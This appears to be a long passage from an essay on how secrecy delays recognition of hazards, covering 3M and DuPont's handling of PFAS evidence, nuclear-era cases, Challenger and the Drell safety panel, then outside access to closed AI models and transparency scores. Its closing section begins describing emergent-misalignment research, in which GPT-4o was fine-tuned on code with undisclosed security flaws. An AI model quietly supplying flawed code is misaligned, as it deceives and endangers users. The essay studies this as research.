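In August 1975 Warren Guy of the University of Florida called 3M to ask whether Scotchgard might be the source of an organic fluorine compound in blood. He and Donald Taves of the University of Rochester had found the compound in samples from five cities in New York and Texas. Lori Swanson, who later sued 3M as Minnesota's attorney general, attached the company's records of the calls to her testimony before Congress (Swanson, 2019, *Testimony of Lori Swanson*). G. H. Crawford of 3M wrote, "We plead ignorance," but he told Guy that Scotchgard was a polymer, not an acid like the one in the blood. Crawford thought the least unlikely source was an ingredient that 3M sold to DuPont for making Teflon, and he noted that he had not told Guy this. A week later another 3M manager, J. D. LaZerte, confirmed that 3M made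 PFOA but would not identify the chemicals in its other products because they were proprietary.

Swanson calls this misleading the scientists, but in the same memo Crawford also recommended exchanging data and samples with them and suggested animal experiments. 3M's conduct over the following months is harder to defend. An internal 3M chronology, *Organic Fluorine Compounds in Blood*, which became public in a 2017 court filing, records that the company's central laboratory found on November 6, 1975, that PFOS matched the compound in Guy and Taves's samples. In December, three 3M employees visited the two scientists and agreed to try to identify the compound. The chronology does not mention the employees telling them about the match.

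Guy and Taves continued to believe that the main compound was PFOA. In 1977 they suggested in print that products such as Scotchgard were the source, so the public record identified a likely source but the wrong compound. According to a later internal history, 3M's lawyers urged the laboratory in 1979 not to reveal that the compound was PFOS, though this claim rests on one chemist's recollection. The same history says that 3M chemists then published a paper suggesting that Guy and Taves had identified the compound correctly. A toxicologist who trusted the published work would have had little reason to study PFOS.

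By June 1976, 3M had tested workers at its Chemolite plant in Minnesota and found up to 1,000 times the normal amount of organic fluorine in their blood. Medical examinations that winter found no abnormalities that the company attributed to the chemicals. In 1978, 3M gave monkeys daily doses of PFOA for 90 days. All the monkeys on the highest dose died, as did three of the four on the next highest. Some of the monkeys that died and some that survived had damage to the bone marrow, spleen and lymph nodes, which are parts of the immune system.

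### Pregnant workers and tap water

In 1981 a rat study linked PFOA to abnormal eyes in fetuses. DuPont had been surveying pregnancies among its exposed workers and found that two of eight babies had eye or tear duct defects, and one of the two also had a single nostril. A third baby had PFOA in its umbilical cord blood. DuPont moved women away from the chemical but told employees that it knew of no evidence that PFOA had caused birth defects at the company. The following year, after a second rat study had less worrying results, it allowed women of childbearing age to return.

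Gaber and colleagues call the transfer "a covert admission of harm". It could equally have been a precaution. Eight pregnancies are too few to show whether the chemical caused the defects, and a much larger study later found no link between PFOA and birth defects. But the women needed to know about the defects and the rat findings to decide whether to go back. The cord blood result also mattered whatever had caused the defects, because it showed that the chemical reached the fetus.

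The advocacy group EWG's *For decades, polluters knew PFAS chemicals were dangerous but hid risks* reports that DuPont found PFAS in the tap water of Little Hocking, Ohio, in 1984. DuPont had set its own guideline of one part per billion for PFOA, also called C8, in the community's drinking water. According to the EPA's settlement memorandum of December 2005, the company understood in 1987 that water in homes near the plant exceeded this level, and confirmed it in 1988 and 1991. In a 1991 draft press release, DuPont said C8 had no known ill effects in humans at the levels detected. In 2000 a local water utility told its customers that C8 was in their water and passed on DuPont's assurance that the company's guidelines protected health.

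### What was secret and what was in print

Gaber and colleagues compared 39 company documents, dating from 1961 to 2006, with published research. Robert Bilott, the lawyer who sent DuPont's papers to the EPA, had obtained the documents through his lawsuits, and they were later donated to an archive at the University of California, San Francisco. The researchers sorted the documents' contents by type of corporate strategy. They concluded that the companies had relied more on "the production of silence" than on manufacturing doubt.

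The documents passed through a plaintiff's lawyer, so although they are good evidence of what particular people at DuPont and 3M knew on particular dates, they cannot show how typical they were of the companies' files, or whether other employees gave reassuring advice in good faith. The researchers acknowledge that the collection is small and expect later documents to strengthen their findings.

They also write that the companies knew by 1970 that PFOA was highly toxic when inhaled, forty years before the public health community. This is too strong. Their own review cites animal studies from the 1980s that reported liver damage, and one of these warned that PFOA "may represent a severe health risk". Their search of the medical literature did not include the word "fluorochemical", which 3M used at the time, so it may have missed other early papers. The delay varied greatly from one finding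 to another:

| Finding | When the company had it | When outsiders could learn of it |
|---|---|---|
| High levels of fluorochemicals in 3M workers' blood | 1976 | 1980, in an article by 3M's medical director |
| Toxic effects in monkeys | 1978 | 1980, partly, in a published review |
| PFOS in the general public's blood | 1975 | 1998, in a report to the EPA |
| PFOA in umbilical cord blood | 1981 | 2001, from Bilott's documents |
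| PFOA in tap water above DuPont's guideline | 1987 | 2001, from Bilott's documents |

The companies published or summarized some findings about workers and laboratory animals within a few years. They withheld for much longer the findings about the public and about workers' babies, which were the most likely to bring in regulators.

Secrecy was one of several obstacles. Chemists could not reliably measure such compounds in blood at low levels until the late 1970s, and few researchers followed up the warnings published in the 1980s. But if 3M had named PFOS in 1976, Taves would have had a specific chemical to pursue. He had been publishing on fluorine in blood since 1968 and had told 3M that his interest was "strong and continuing." He and other outside scientists would very likely have found out how widespread PFOS was in less than twenty years.

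### 3M changes course

By the late 1990s 3M had partly lost track of its own findings. The person who wrote the internal history of the 1970s blood tests repeatedly asked whether anyone could still find the old reports. In 1997 a manager asked a young chemist, Kris Hansen, to test human blood for the company's chemicals. ProPublica's *How 3M executives convinced a scientist the forever chemicals she found* (2024) reports that she found them and that her bosses halted her work.

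In May 1998, 3M told the EPA that PFOS was in the blood of animals. Richard Purdy, an environmental specialist at 3M, thought the company had left out the most important evidence. The animals included eaglets that had eaten only fish from remote lakes, a sign that the chemical was spreading through the food chain. Purdy resigned in March 1999 and sent his resignation letter to the EPA. He put the risk to sea mammals at "greater than 100%", which cannot be a probability. He probably meant that their estimated exposure was above a harmful level.

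Purdy also wrote that 3M had told staff not to write down their thoughts or discuss the problem by email, because a court might read them. He said this had "stymied intellectual development on the issue". Fear of lawsuits discouraged colleagues from pooling what they knew, much as compartmentalization does.

On May 16, 2000, 3M announced that it would stop making PFOS and related chemicals. 3M (2000) said that its products were safe and that it made the decision in anticipation of growing attention to persistent materials. EHS Today's *3M To Phase Out Chemicals Used in Scotchgard Line* reports a different account from the EPA, which said that the announcement followed negotiations and that 3M's own data showed a possible long-term risk to health and the environment.

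### The duty to report

In the late 1990s, Bilott brought his first case against DuPont on behalf of a landowner named Tennant. The company had dumped sludge containing PFOA on Tennant's property. A plaintiff in an American lawsuit can demand relevant documents from the other side, a process called discovery. On March 6, 2001, Bilott sent the EPA copies of papers he had obtained this way, including the cord blood result and the tap water measurements.

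The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 requires a company to inform the EPA immediately when it obtains information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that a chemical presents a substantial risk. The EPA accused DuPont of withholding the cord blood result for almost twenty years. At the maximum daily rate, fines for that count alone would have come to about $184 million. In December 2005 DuPont settled all eight counts by agreeing to pay a $10.25 million fine, then the agency's largest administrative penalty, and to spend $6.25 million on environmental projects. It did not admit liability, and a spokesperson said the company had interpreted the reporting rules differently (*DuPont PFOA Settlement Includes $16.5 Million in Fines, Upgrades*, 2005).

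The EPA accepted so much less partly because it might have lost in court. DuPont was ready to argue that the cord blood result only confirmed animal data it had already submitted. A five-year time limit might also have ruled out most of the fines, so DuPont would have benefited from withholding the result for so long. The judge was also unsure whether an earlier EPA amnesty program had waived the agency's right to punish DuPont over the tap water.

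The law also left companies to judge their own evidence. Around 1978 a 3M committee considered whether the company's toxicity results met the standard that would have required 3M to notify the government within 15 days. According to the Star Tribune's *3M's support for PFAS could cost taxpayers billions of dollars*, the minutes show that the committee decided the evidence was too weak. A month later it "urgently recommended" reducing workers' exposure.

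A duty to report what a company knows can also discourage it from finding out more, and reporting laws for AI developers share this problem. In the 1980s, 3M chemist Eric Reiner asked for permission to test whether some of the firm's fluorochemicals were biodegradable. His division refused, partly because it was certain that they were not and saw no benefit in "generating this negative data". The German branch commissioned a test anyway, but the laboratory used an unsuitable method and reported that one of the chemicals broke down. The German authorities believed the result. In December 1988, Reiner warned his colleagues that it was not in 3M's long-term interest "to perpetuate the myth" of biodegradability.

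Even when a company reports its findings, it can ask the EPA to withhold the chemical's name from the public as confidential business information. DuPont did this for three perfluorinated chemicals whose rat studies it had failed to submit. In a later case, the EPA penalized the company over 57 more rat studies, and the Center for Public Integrity again could not name the chemicals. Such claims protect formulas from competitors, but people who learn that an unnamed chemical harmed rats cannot check whether it is in their local water.

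3M later paid the EPA $1.5 million to settle 244 alleged violations, neither admitting nor denying them. Only some concerned PFAS.

### Evidence of harm

Bilott also brought a class action for people who drank the contaminated water. Under a settlement that a West Virginia court approved in February 2005, DuPont paid for a study of whether PFOA had made them ill. Three epidemiologists, the C8 Science Panel, analyzed data from about 70,000 residents for a "probable link", defined as a connection that was more likely than not. By 2012 they had found probable links to six conditions: high cholesterol, ulcerative colitis, thyroid disease, testicular cancer, kidney cancer, and high blood pressure in pregnancy. They found none to birth defects, adult-onset diabetes, stroke, asthma, or more than a dozen other cancers. DuPont later agreed to pay about $671 million to more than 3,500 people with personal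 injury claims.

3M has consistently denied that the chemicals harm people at the levels found in the environment. Its senior vice president Denise Rutherford told Congress in September 2019 that the weight of evidence had not established harm (Rutherford, 2019, *Testimony of Denise Rutherford, PhD*). She said that highly exposed 3M workers averaged 1,130 parts per billion of PFOA in their blood in 2000, compared with 5 in the general population, yet the company's studies taken together did not show that it had made them ill. This evidence from workers supports a reasonable argument about healthy adults but a weak one about fetuses and infants. Rutherford also said that new technology in the 1990s had revealed the chemicals in the general population, although 3M's laboratory had matched PFOS to the public's blood in 1975.

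The evidence has grown since she spoke. In 2022 the National Academies found sufficient evidence linking PFAS to slower growth in fetuses and infants, weaker antibody responses, high cholesterol and kidney cancer. In 2023 the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified PFOA as a human carcinogen and PFOS as a possible one. The link between PFOA and kidney cancer is among the best supported, because the West Virginia panel and later reviewers reached the same conclusion. The National Academies rated the evidence on thyroid disease and ulcerative colitis as only suggestive. Studies of autism and attention disorders have produced inconsistent results.

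Scientists also disagree about how much exposure is safe, especially for the immune system. In 2016 the EPA declined to base its PFOS guideline on immune effects because it considered the data inadequate, while New Jersey based its own limit on those effects. The EPA later relied on children's antibody responses to vaccines and proposed an enforceable drinking water limit of 4 parts per trillion each for PFOA and PFOS, compared with DuPont's earlier PFOA guideline of 1,000 parts per trillion.

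Grandjean, who has led much of the research on vaccines, accuses 3M scientists of leaving less favorable results out of a published study of workers, though a fuller draft had included them. Minnesota paid him as an expert in its case against the company. One of 3M's experts in that case accused him of attributing motives to the company without evidence.

### How the files became public

Minnesota sued 3M in 2010 for polluting its groundwater. The company handed over 27 million pages of documents and settled for $850 million in February 2018, on the morning the trial was due to begin. Type Investigations (2018) reports that the attorney general's office then released a large set of the documents. They include 2008 emails in which a professor who edited scientific journals and was being paid by 3M advised the company to keep "bad" papers out of the literature because they could be hard to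 refute in court.

Some of these files had already left the company. Crawford's 1975 memo bears the stamp of *Palmer v. 3M*, which began in 2004, according to its case number. 3M had released the memo to the plaintiffs' lawyers under a protective order, which lets lawyers use confidential documents in a case but not publish them. Parties can also settle and agree to keep the evidence sealed, which gives a company that fears what its files would reveal a reason to pay before trial. Gaber and colleagues argue that settlements with chemical makers should require them to release their documents. Minnesota could insist on openness more easily than a sick resident who needed the money, because a public official brought the case on behalf of the state.

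Lawyers would have found it much harder to get such files from a classified program. A court can order a company to produce a trade secret and limit who sees it, but the government can refuse to produce military secrets even when a plaintiff needs them. Purdy could mail his complaint to a regulator, whereas an employee who sent classified results to someone without clearance might go to prison. DuPont also lacked the legal immunity that defeated lawsuits by cancer victims downwind of the Nevada tests. No national interest justified hiding what PFOS did to animals, even though the Navy wanted 3M's firefighting foam.

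Crawford's memo stayed out of public view for more than forty years, well past the usual 25-year limit for classified documents. The public saw it only because people who believed they had been harmed found lawyers willing to spend years on their cases. On November 3, 2026, 3M agreed to pay up to $7.35 billion to as many as 120,000 people who say that contaminated groundwater made them ill. The company admitted no liability and can withdraw if too few claimants accept (Boone, 2026, *3M agrees to pay more than $7 billion to settle 'forever chemical'*).

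## Why the hazards were missed, and what can be said for secrecy

Secrecy delayed recognition far more in some of the seven cases than in others. The Manhattan Project has two rows in the table because physicists found two separate hazards there. The last column gives a judgment about whether a rule or decision kept information from someone who would probably have acted on it.

| Hazard | First evidence | Who held it | When people able to act knew | When the public knew | Support for secrecy as the cause |
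|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Igniting the atmosphere | 1942 | Physicists at Berkeley | 1942 | 1946 | None, since insiders raised the question at once |
| Uranium stores at Oak Ridge | During the war | Los Alamos physicists | During the war | After the war | Strong |
| Fallout from Castle Bravo | 1953 | Scientists in the test program | 1953, but unconvinced until March 1954 | March 1954, with figures in February 1955 | Weak for the bad forecast, strong for the missing figures |
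| Iodine-131 from the Nevada tests | 1952 | Atomic Energy Commission | 1952 for sheep, 1962 for children | 1963 for Utah, 1997 for the whole country | Moderate in the early 1950s, weak later |
| Electromagnetic pulse from high bursts | 1958 | Weapons testers | 1963 in the military, 2021 for official civilian figures | 1965 in a journal, 1981 more widely | Moderate for the wrong theory, strong for the slow-pulse figures |
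| Nuclear winter | 1982 | Two chemists working in the open | 1982 | 1982 | Very weak |
| Control rods at Chernobyl | 1983, perhaps earlier | Soviet design institutes | 1983 for designers, after the accident for operators | 1987 | Moderate for the 1975 accident, weak for the 1983 discovery |
| PFOS in the public's blood | 1975 | 3M | 1975 at 3M, 1998 at the EPA | About 2000 | Strong |

The length of a delay is weak evidence of its cause. Scientists overlooked the danger of smoke for decades, almost entirely for reasons other than secrecy. Secrecy was the main cause of the much shorter delay at Oak Ridge, where the physicists removed the danger during the war.

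### Four ways to miss a hazard

At Oak Ridge, Chernobyl, 3M and DuPont, people who had evidence of the hazards failed to pass it on to those who needed it. The military also failed to share its figures for the slow electromagnetic pulse. The Army was guarding against spies, the Soviet institutes did not pursue the matter, and the companies were protecting their products. The remedy usually took little effort, such as a talk about neutrons or a warning in an operating manual.

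Secrecy can also keep out people who might correct an error. Insiders who do not know they are wrong have no warning to pass on, so someone without a stake in the answer has to check the work, and needs the measurements to do it. Bethe's theory of the electromagnetic pulse is the clearest example. Others are the Commission's assurances about strontium-90 and the design of the Chernobyl reactor. The Bravo forecast fits less well, because the best available measurements were misleading. The calculation of whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere was right, although it also had almost no independent check.

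No one was responsible for asking where the smoke from burning cities would go, or for testing milk in Utah in 1953. Eden's organizational frames explain part of this. Opening the files would not have helped directly, because they contained no answer. *Lessons from the Cold War on Information Hazards*, an essay on an internet forum, argues that secrecy made such gaps more likely because each military service and agency planned alone. It points out that President Eisenhower learned that the Air Force's war plans were excessive but commissioned no study of their lasting environmental effects. He did hear Libby's short briefing on the weather.

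Finally, officials and managers withheld information to protect a program or a product. The Atomic Energy Commission did this with the Bravo figures and the first veterinary reports on the Utah sheep, Soviet officials did it after Chernobyl, and 3M and DuPont did it with PFAS. To outsiders, this can look the same as failing to pass on a message, and the PFAS case involved both. The difference is whether those who held the information gained from other people's ignorance. Better procedures can fix forgetfulness, but an organization that benefits from silence is unlikely to disclose what it knows until a court, a regulator or a legislature can force it to.

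### Secrecy that nobody intends

An organization's structure can also keep information from its own members. After the space shuttle Challenger exploded in January 1986, the sociologist Diane Vaughan spent years studying why NASA had launched it. One of her explanations was what she called structural secrecy. Psych Safety's *The Challenger Launch Decision* explains that the division of labor, the barriers between work groups and the layers of management prevented anyone from putting all the information together. *Secrecy at Work* cites the philosopher Sissela Bok's view that concealment must be intentional to count as secrecy, but Vaughan's term covers cases in which nobody meant to conceal anything.

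Structural secrecy can't fully explain the Challenger accident, because NASA's managers heard a warning before the launch and went ahead. Vaughan therefore added a second idea, the normalization of deviance. On earlier flights, hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets. Each time the crew came home safely, engineers and managers grew more willing to accept the damage.

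In the last paragraph of her 1996 book, Vaughan predicted another accident. Columbia broke up on February 1, 2003, after a piece of insulating foam struck its wing during launch. Foam had come loose on every earlier flight, and the program's manager said the next day, "We were comfortable with it." In *NASA Revisited*, Vaughan (2006) recounts that engineers had asked for satellite pictures of the damage, but managers refused because they had decided, without adequate data, that the damage could wait until after landing.

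NASA launched its shuttles on live television, and Vaughan's diagnosis had been in print for seven years. Openness to the public evidently did not ensure that a worried engineer's question would reach someone prepared to act on it. This is a serious objection to the idea that declassification alone can prevent such failures.

Structural secrecy fits several of these cases. One Soviet ministry designed the Chernobyl reactor and another ran it. By the late 1990s 3M could no longer find some of its blood tests. The concept fits Oak Ridge less well, because the Army divided knowledge there on purpose, although it did not intend to hide a danger from the chemists. It does not fit 3M's meeting with Guy and Taves in December 1975, because the 3M visitors' own laboratory had already matched the compound. Every large organization divides its work, so "structural secrecy" can become an excuse that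 leaves nobody responsible. The concept explains a failure only where no one person had both the evidence and a reason to recognize its importance.

Deliberate secrecy can make structural secrecy worse. PSNet's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2005), a summary for hospital safety staff, notes that groups within NASA tended to keep information to themselves. A NASA engineer could still telephone a colleague in another department, but in a classified program the same call may break the law if the colleague lacks a need to know.

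### Critics of classification

In *Removing Knowledge* (2004), the historian of science Peter Galison argues that classification, which he calls "the art of nontransmission", can't work as its designers intend. If officials classify a whole field, they bury themselves in documents and obstruct their own side's work. If they try to remove only the critical facts, readers can often reconstruct them from related facts that remain public. Galison roughly estimates that American officials classified 330 million pages in 2001, more than five times the number of pages Harvard's libraries added that year.

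A warning about a hazard is easy to lose among so many secret documents. Galison cites a 1995 estimate that the Department of Energy's reviewers would need 9,000 years to go through its existing ones. A measurement of fallout may therefore stay secret long after anyone has a reason to hide it, because no reviewer has reached it.

Galison also describes how classifiers distinguish "subjective" from "objective" secrets. Subjective secrets, such as the date of an attack, are arbitrary and soon lose their value. Objective secrets are technical, and anyone with enough skill and equipment can discover them. By this definition, most of the hazards in the table were objective secrets. Hiding how far fallout travels could delay rivals only for a limited time, since they could find out themselves, but people downwind had no laboratory to do so.

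His most ambitious claim is that open review would have stopped some very expensive failures, including the nuclear-powered airplane and the X-ray laser. This is hard to test, since open agencies also pursue bad ideas for years. But a government task force advising the Pentagon, chaired by the physicist Frederick Seitz, had reached a similar view in 1970. It warned that classifying technical information "may easily do far more harm than good by stifling critical discussion".

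In 1997 the Commission on Protecting and Reducing Government Secrecy, chaired by Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan, quoted that warning and described secrecy as a form of regulation in which the public cannot know what the rules cover. People can calculate what an ordinary regulation costs them and complain, but a family drinking contaminated milk cannot object to the secrecy of a measurement it has never heard of. The commission put the direct cost of protecting secrets, including expenses such as guards and clearances, at more than $5.6 billion in 1995, but did not try to count the harm from missed criticism.

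The commission wanted a law requiring officials to weigh the public benefit of disclosure and to leave information unclassified in cases of significant doubt. Twenty years later, a witness told Congress in testimony published by Unredacted that most of the commission's recommendations had never taken effect.

Alex Wellerstein, who wrote *Restricted Data*, a history of American nuclear secrecy, offers a less sinister explanation for the system's growth. In an interview with D’Agostino (2021), he described an official deciding whether to release one small technical fact. Releasing it would usually bring a modest benefit, perhaps to some branch of physics, while at worst it could help a hostile state build a bomb. Keeping it secret for another few years is therefore sensible. But thousands of such decisions produce what he calls an "incredibly swollen collection of secrets", and even scholars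 begin to assume that they can't usefully discuss the subject.

That habit of silence may do as much harm as the secrets themselves. Wellerstein says that plenty of information about presidential control of nuclear weapons is public, yet experts still tell him they can't judge the subject because too much is classified. People who believe the important facts are hidden are less likely to work with the facts they have. Yet Lapp was able to estimate fallout in 1955 from the facts he had.

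### The case for secrecy

Wellerstein also observes that campaigners against secrecy usually accept some of it and trust themselves to decide what should stay secret. Their strongest reason for accepting it is that secrecy may slow the spread of nuclear weapons. If a missing fact adds a year to a country's program, diplomats have another year to stop it. Wellerstein thinks this argument is reasonable but hard to prove, because countries' weapons programs have mostly succeeded or failed for other reasons, such as politics and expense. Spies gave the Soviet Union detailed information about the American bomb, but Soviet scientists used it mainly to check and coordinate their own work.

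Some documents have clearly mattered, however. The engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan stole plans for uranium-enrichment machines from a Dutch contractor, and Pakistan, Iran, Libya and North Korea all obtained help from his network. Jonathan Hunt recounts the case in *Roundtable Review 15-11* (Rindzevičiūtė, Falcone and colleagues, 2023), a discussion of Wellerstein's book. Only Pakistan and North Korea built weapons, so the plans were not enough on their own, but they almost certainly saved at least one of the four countries some time. The wartime decision to withhold results about carbon had a clearer effect on the German reactor program. American physicists had begun withholding such results voluntarily, before the government required it.

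In a 2011 paper, the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the name "information hazard" to the risk that spreading true information will cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The information might be detailed data, such as a weapon's blueprint, or just an idea that tells a capable person what to try. Bostrom adds that drawing attention to public information can also be dangerous, because it shows a would-be attacker which of many published facts matter. On this view, an official may still have reason not to confirm a document that is already in a library. AI companies make a related argument for keeping their most capable models closed.

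Disclosure is also irreversible, whereas withheld information can still be published later. In the 1950s the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which generally opposed secrecy, chose not to publish some information about the hydrogen bomb. Irreversibility is a good reason for caution when the possible harm is very large and the benefit of publishing can wait, but a much weaker one when people are being harmed in the meantime, as they were near the PFAS plants.

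Secret programs have also found hazards themselves. The Manhattan Project caught both dangers in the table. Engineers at the Sandia weapons laboratory developed a better system for preventing accidental nuclear detonations in 1972, without any outside campaign. LA-602 may even have stated doubts more frankly because it was confidential, whereas fear of lawsuits discouraged such frankness at 3M.

Critics of Wellerstein's book think it gives too little weight to the damage secrecy did. Sam Lebovic and Kaeten Mistry argue in the same discussion that the failed effort to keep the bomb secret helped sour relations with the Soviet Union and made the world more dangerous. Wellerstein replies that he finds such large effects hard to separate from everything else that was happening. In the book, he wrote "I still don't know" about whether nuclear secrecy works.

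The case for secrecy is strongest for designs and manufacturing methods, but most of the people harmed by the hazards in the table did not need to know about either. The Rongelap islanders needed to know that they should wash, and Utah parents needed to know which milk to avoid. A few facts, such as the composition of the Bravo ash or the weak points of a power grid, could also help an enemy. That justifies withholding those details, but not keeping a warning from the people at risk.

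### What the choice of cases leaves out

All seven cases are famous because something went wrong or someone found a danger late, so they cannot show how often secret programs miss hazards, or whether they do so more often than open ones. That comparison would require a list of every hazard each kind of program faced, including those that were noticed and fixed within days. No such list exists, and a danger that a classified laboratory removed quietly leaves no lawsuit and perhaps no public document. The Moynihan commission had the same trouble when it looked for recent examples of successful wartime secrecy, because most were still classified.

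The missing evidence could also make secrecy look better than it is, because the table leaves out hazards that programs have hidden successfully and errors that no outsider has yet found. Differences in record keeping skew the evidence further. Governments usually have to preserve their secret papers, some of which historians eventually see, while companies may destroy theirs. Most of what we know about PFAS comes from the few firms that plaintiffs sued.

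Nuclear weapon accidents show how the choice of case can change one's conclusions about secrecy. In *Assessment of the Safety of US Nuclear Weapons*, written in 1990 to answer questions from a congressional committee, the Livermore physicist Ray Kidder called the nuclear safety record of American weapons "perfect" over 45 years. Other experts agreed that no accident had ever produced a nuclear explosion. That record alone might suggest that secret programs manage danger very well. But a good record over a few decades can partly reflect luck, and three experts with full clearances soon reported that serious problems had gone unattended for years.

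Comparisons within a case avoid some of this bias because the science and the date are the same. The Japanese analysis of the Bravo ash is evidence for openness. The errors of Bethe and Kompaneets, one secret and one published, show no clear advantage for openness. Seven cases are too few to say which result is more typical.

### Letting independent experts in

Giving independent experts security clearances to examine secret programs can reduce the harm of secrecy without publishing secrets. This often happens only after a scare. The Los Angeles Times' *Workers’ Lives Imperiled, House Panel Says* reports that after Chernobyl, the Energy Department asked the National Academy of Sciences to study the safety of its weapons plants. An assistant secretary conceded that the department had not overseen the plants with consistent care.

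The best-documented example began in the spring of 1990, when the public learned that the weapons laboratories had recommended taking a short-range missile off bombers on runway alert. The laboratories feared that an accident might scatter plutonium or even cause a nuclear explosion. The House Armed Services Committee, joined by its Senate counterpart, asked three physicists for an independent review. Sidney Drell of Stanford chaired the panel. The other members were John Foster, a former director of Livermore, and Charles Townes, who had won a Nobel Prize for work that led to the laser.

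The committee let them decide what they needed to see, and the Energy Secretary promised his department's full cooperation. They received classified briefings, examined the findings of two earlier government reviews, and visited a submarine base and a bomber base, but ran out of time to visit any Army units in the field. Their report, the House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990), had a public part with their findings and recommendations and a secret part that discussed individual weapons.

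The panel found that serious problems "known for at least a decade" had remained unattended, though it found no hidden catastrophe. An earlier review had criticized the delay between 1973, when engineers identified ways to make the stockpile safer, and 1984, when modifications began. By 1990 only a quarter of the weapons contained a safer explosive that had been available since 1979. For years the military had put building new weapons ahead of improving old ones, and had given priority to range and explosive power. The panel singled out the Navy's newest submarine missile, whose designers had made such choices in 1983, and asked the government to reconsider them.

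It also explained why insiders had been slow to object. The armed service that would use a weapon chaired the main groups that reviewed its safety, and most members of those groups reported to that service. The Energy Department was supposed to provide a counterweight, but for more than three years it had no permanent official in the relevant post. The people involved already had access to the secrets, so sharing more secrets within the government would not have fixed these failures of incentives and staffing.

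The panel recommended permanent "red teams", groups of experts who would search for dangers the designers had overlooked. No member could belong to the team developing the weapon. If the two sides disagreed, the red team could take the dispute as far as the Secretaries of Defense and Energy. The panel also wanted to reverse the burden of proof, so that supporters of a weapon would have to show it was safe and could not rely on a "lack of evidence that it is unsafe".

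Red teams give critics access to secret data and make it someone's job to ask awkward questions, which addresses two of the reasons people missed hazards. But whoever appoints a red team still limits its scope. The Drell panel took the existence of nuclear forces as given and concentrated on accidents, as Congress had asked. A similar panel in 1970 would have had no reason to consider what burning cities might do to the climate.

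The panel's independence was also limited. It noted that expertise in nuclear weapons was concentrated in a few contractors and government laboratories. Anyone qualified to serve had probably worked for or advised one of them, or hoped to do so again. The panel was still blunt, but these ties are a reason to publish as much as possible, so that readers without them can judge the reasoning. Congress printed the report publicly, which also made it harder for the departments to ignore the findings.

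The Los Alamos Study Group's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* concludes that by the mid-1990s the government had dealt with most of the panel's concerns, partly by retiring older weapons. This judgment carries some weight because the group is a critic of the weapons laboratories. It is unclear how much credit the panel deserves. The government had taken the missile off alert and begun modifying some artillery shells before the panel reported, and it would have retired many old weapons anyway because the Cold War had ended.

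Reviewers can't compel the changes they recommend. The two earlier reviews, in 1985 and 1988, had prompted the government to create a joint weapons council and then a safety committee, yet the Drell panel still found old problems unresolved. Foster later chaired another panel for Congress. In that panel's letter, Agnew, Foster and colleagues (2002) recalled that their two previous reports had described a "disturbing gap" between the government's stated policy of keeping the stockpile safe and reliable and what it was doing.

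## Closed AI companies: what outside researchers can and cannot examine

Congress sent the Drell panel into the weapons laboratories and let it decide what it needed to see. By contrast, researchers who want to examine a closed AI model usually get only the access its developer offers. They have still found serious failures, but there are others that outsiders cannot detect, and the public knows about those only because a company chose to publish them.

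### Levels of access

Most people use an AI model through a chat website or an app, where they may notice a bad answer but can't tell how common it is or why the model gave it. A programming interface lets a customer's own software send questions to the model, so a researcher can ask the same thing thousands of times and measure how often the model fails. Some developers also let customers fine-tune a model (train it further on their own examples), though the weights stay on the developer's computers.

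Someone who has the weights can study the model's inner workings and repeat an experiment years later. Training records document the data, the rewards and the engineers' mistakes that shaped the model's behavior. Internal deployment can expose failures that appear only when a model works for days on real tasks, sometimes with fewer safeguards than the public version.

| Access | Who usually has it | What it can reveal | What it usually leaves hidden |
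|---|---|---|---|
| Public chat | Anyone | Obvious errors, flattery, bad advice | How often they occur |
| Programming interface | Paying customers | Failure rates and changes between versions | Causes inside the model |
| Fine-tuning | Customers, for some models | How further training changes behavior | What changed in the weights |
| Weights | Anyone, if the developer releases them | Internal signs of a failure | The data and rewards used in training |
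| Training records | Staff | Mistakes in training and their effects | Behavior in situations nobody has tried |
| Internal deployment | Staff and a few invited evaluators | Failures of unreleased models | Whatever nobody monitors |

A person can have one of these kinds of access without the others. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can inspect every number in it, yet may learn nothing about the data used to train it. Many models produce written reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. This is often the best evidence of the goal behind a model's behavior, but companies commonly show customers only a summary of it.

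### What companies publish

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores AI companies out of 100 for the information they disclose about their main models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies. The average was 40, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 2023 average of 37. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta were in the middle group, which averaged 36. Wan and colleagues suspect that large companies want to avoid a bad ranking but see little benefit in a very good one.

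The fall from 58 to 40 overstates the decline in transparency. The researchers rewrote many of the questions in 2025 and scored four companies for the first time, including xAI and Midjourney. They also had to compile the information themselves for six companies, among them Anthropic and xAI, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025). Companies that submitted their own reports scored considerably higher, so a low score partly reflects unwillingness to take part. But some companies did stop disclosing information. AI21 Labs disclosed in 2024 how much computing power and energy it had used for training, but did not do so in 2025.

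Companies disclose least about their training data, the computing power they use, and what happens after release, including who uses a model and with what effects. They publish more about their safety tests, but often not enough for others to repeat them. None of the 13 companies adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the test questions. A model that was trained on the questions can score well from memory, so readers cannot tell what a high score means.

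A company can release its models' weights and still be secretive in other respects. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba all released the weights of their main models, yet they averaged only 30 on the Index. The Index also covers whether a company publishes its policies on whistleblowers and on legal action against outsiders who test its models in good faith. Without a promise that the company won't take such action, a researcher may have to break the terms of use to look for a dangerous failure.

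The 2025 scores are for models that the companies have since replaced, and some safety reports have become much longer. Google published its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro in April 2025, weeks after releasing the model. A governance expert quoted in Kahn and Nolan's *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* called the report "meager". Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has more than 90 pages and includes sections on independent testing for dangers such as cyberattacks and manipulation. Outsiders can learn much more from the later report, but Google still chose what to put in it.

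### Emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment, in which training a model to do one bad thing makes it behave badly in unrelated ways, is the best example of a failure that outsiders discovered. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of programming help. In each example, the assistant supplied code with a security flaw without mentioning it.

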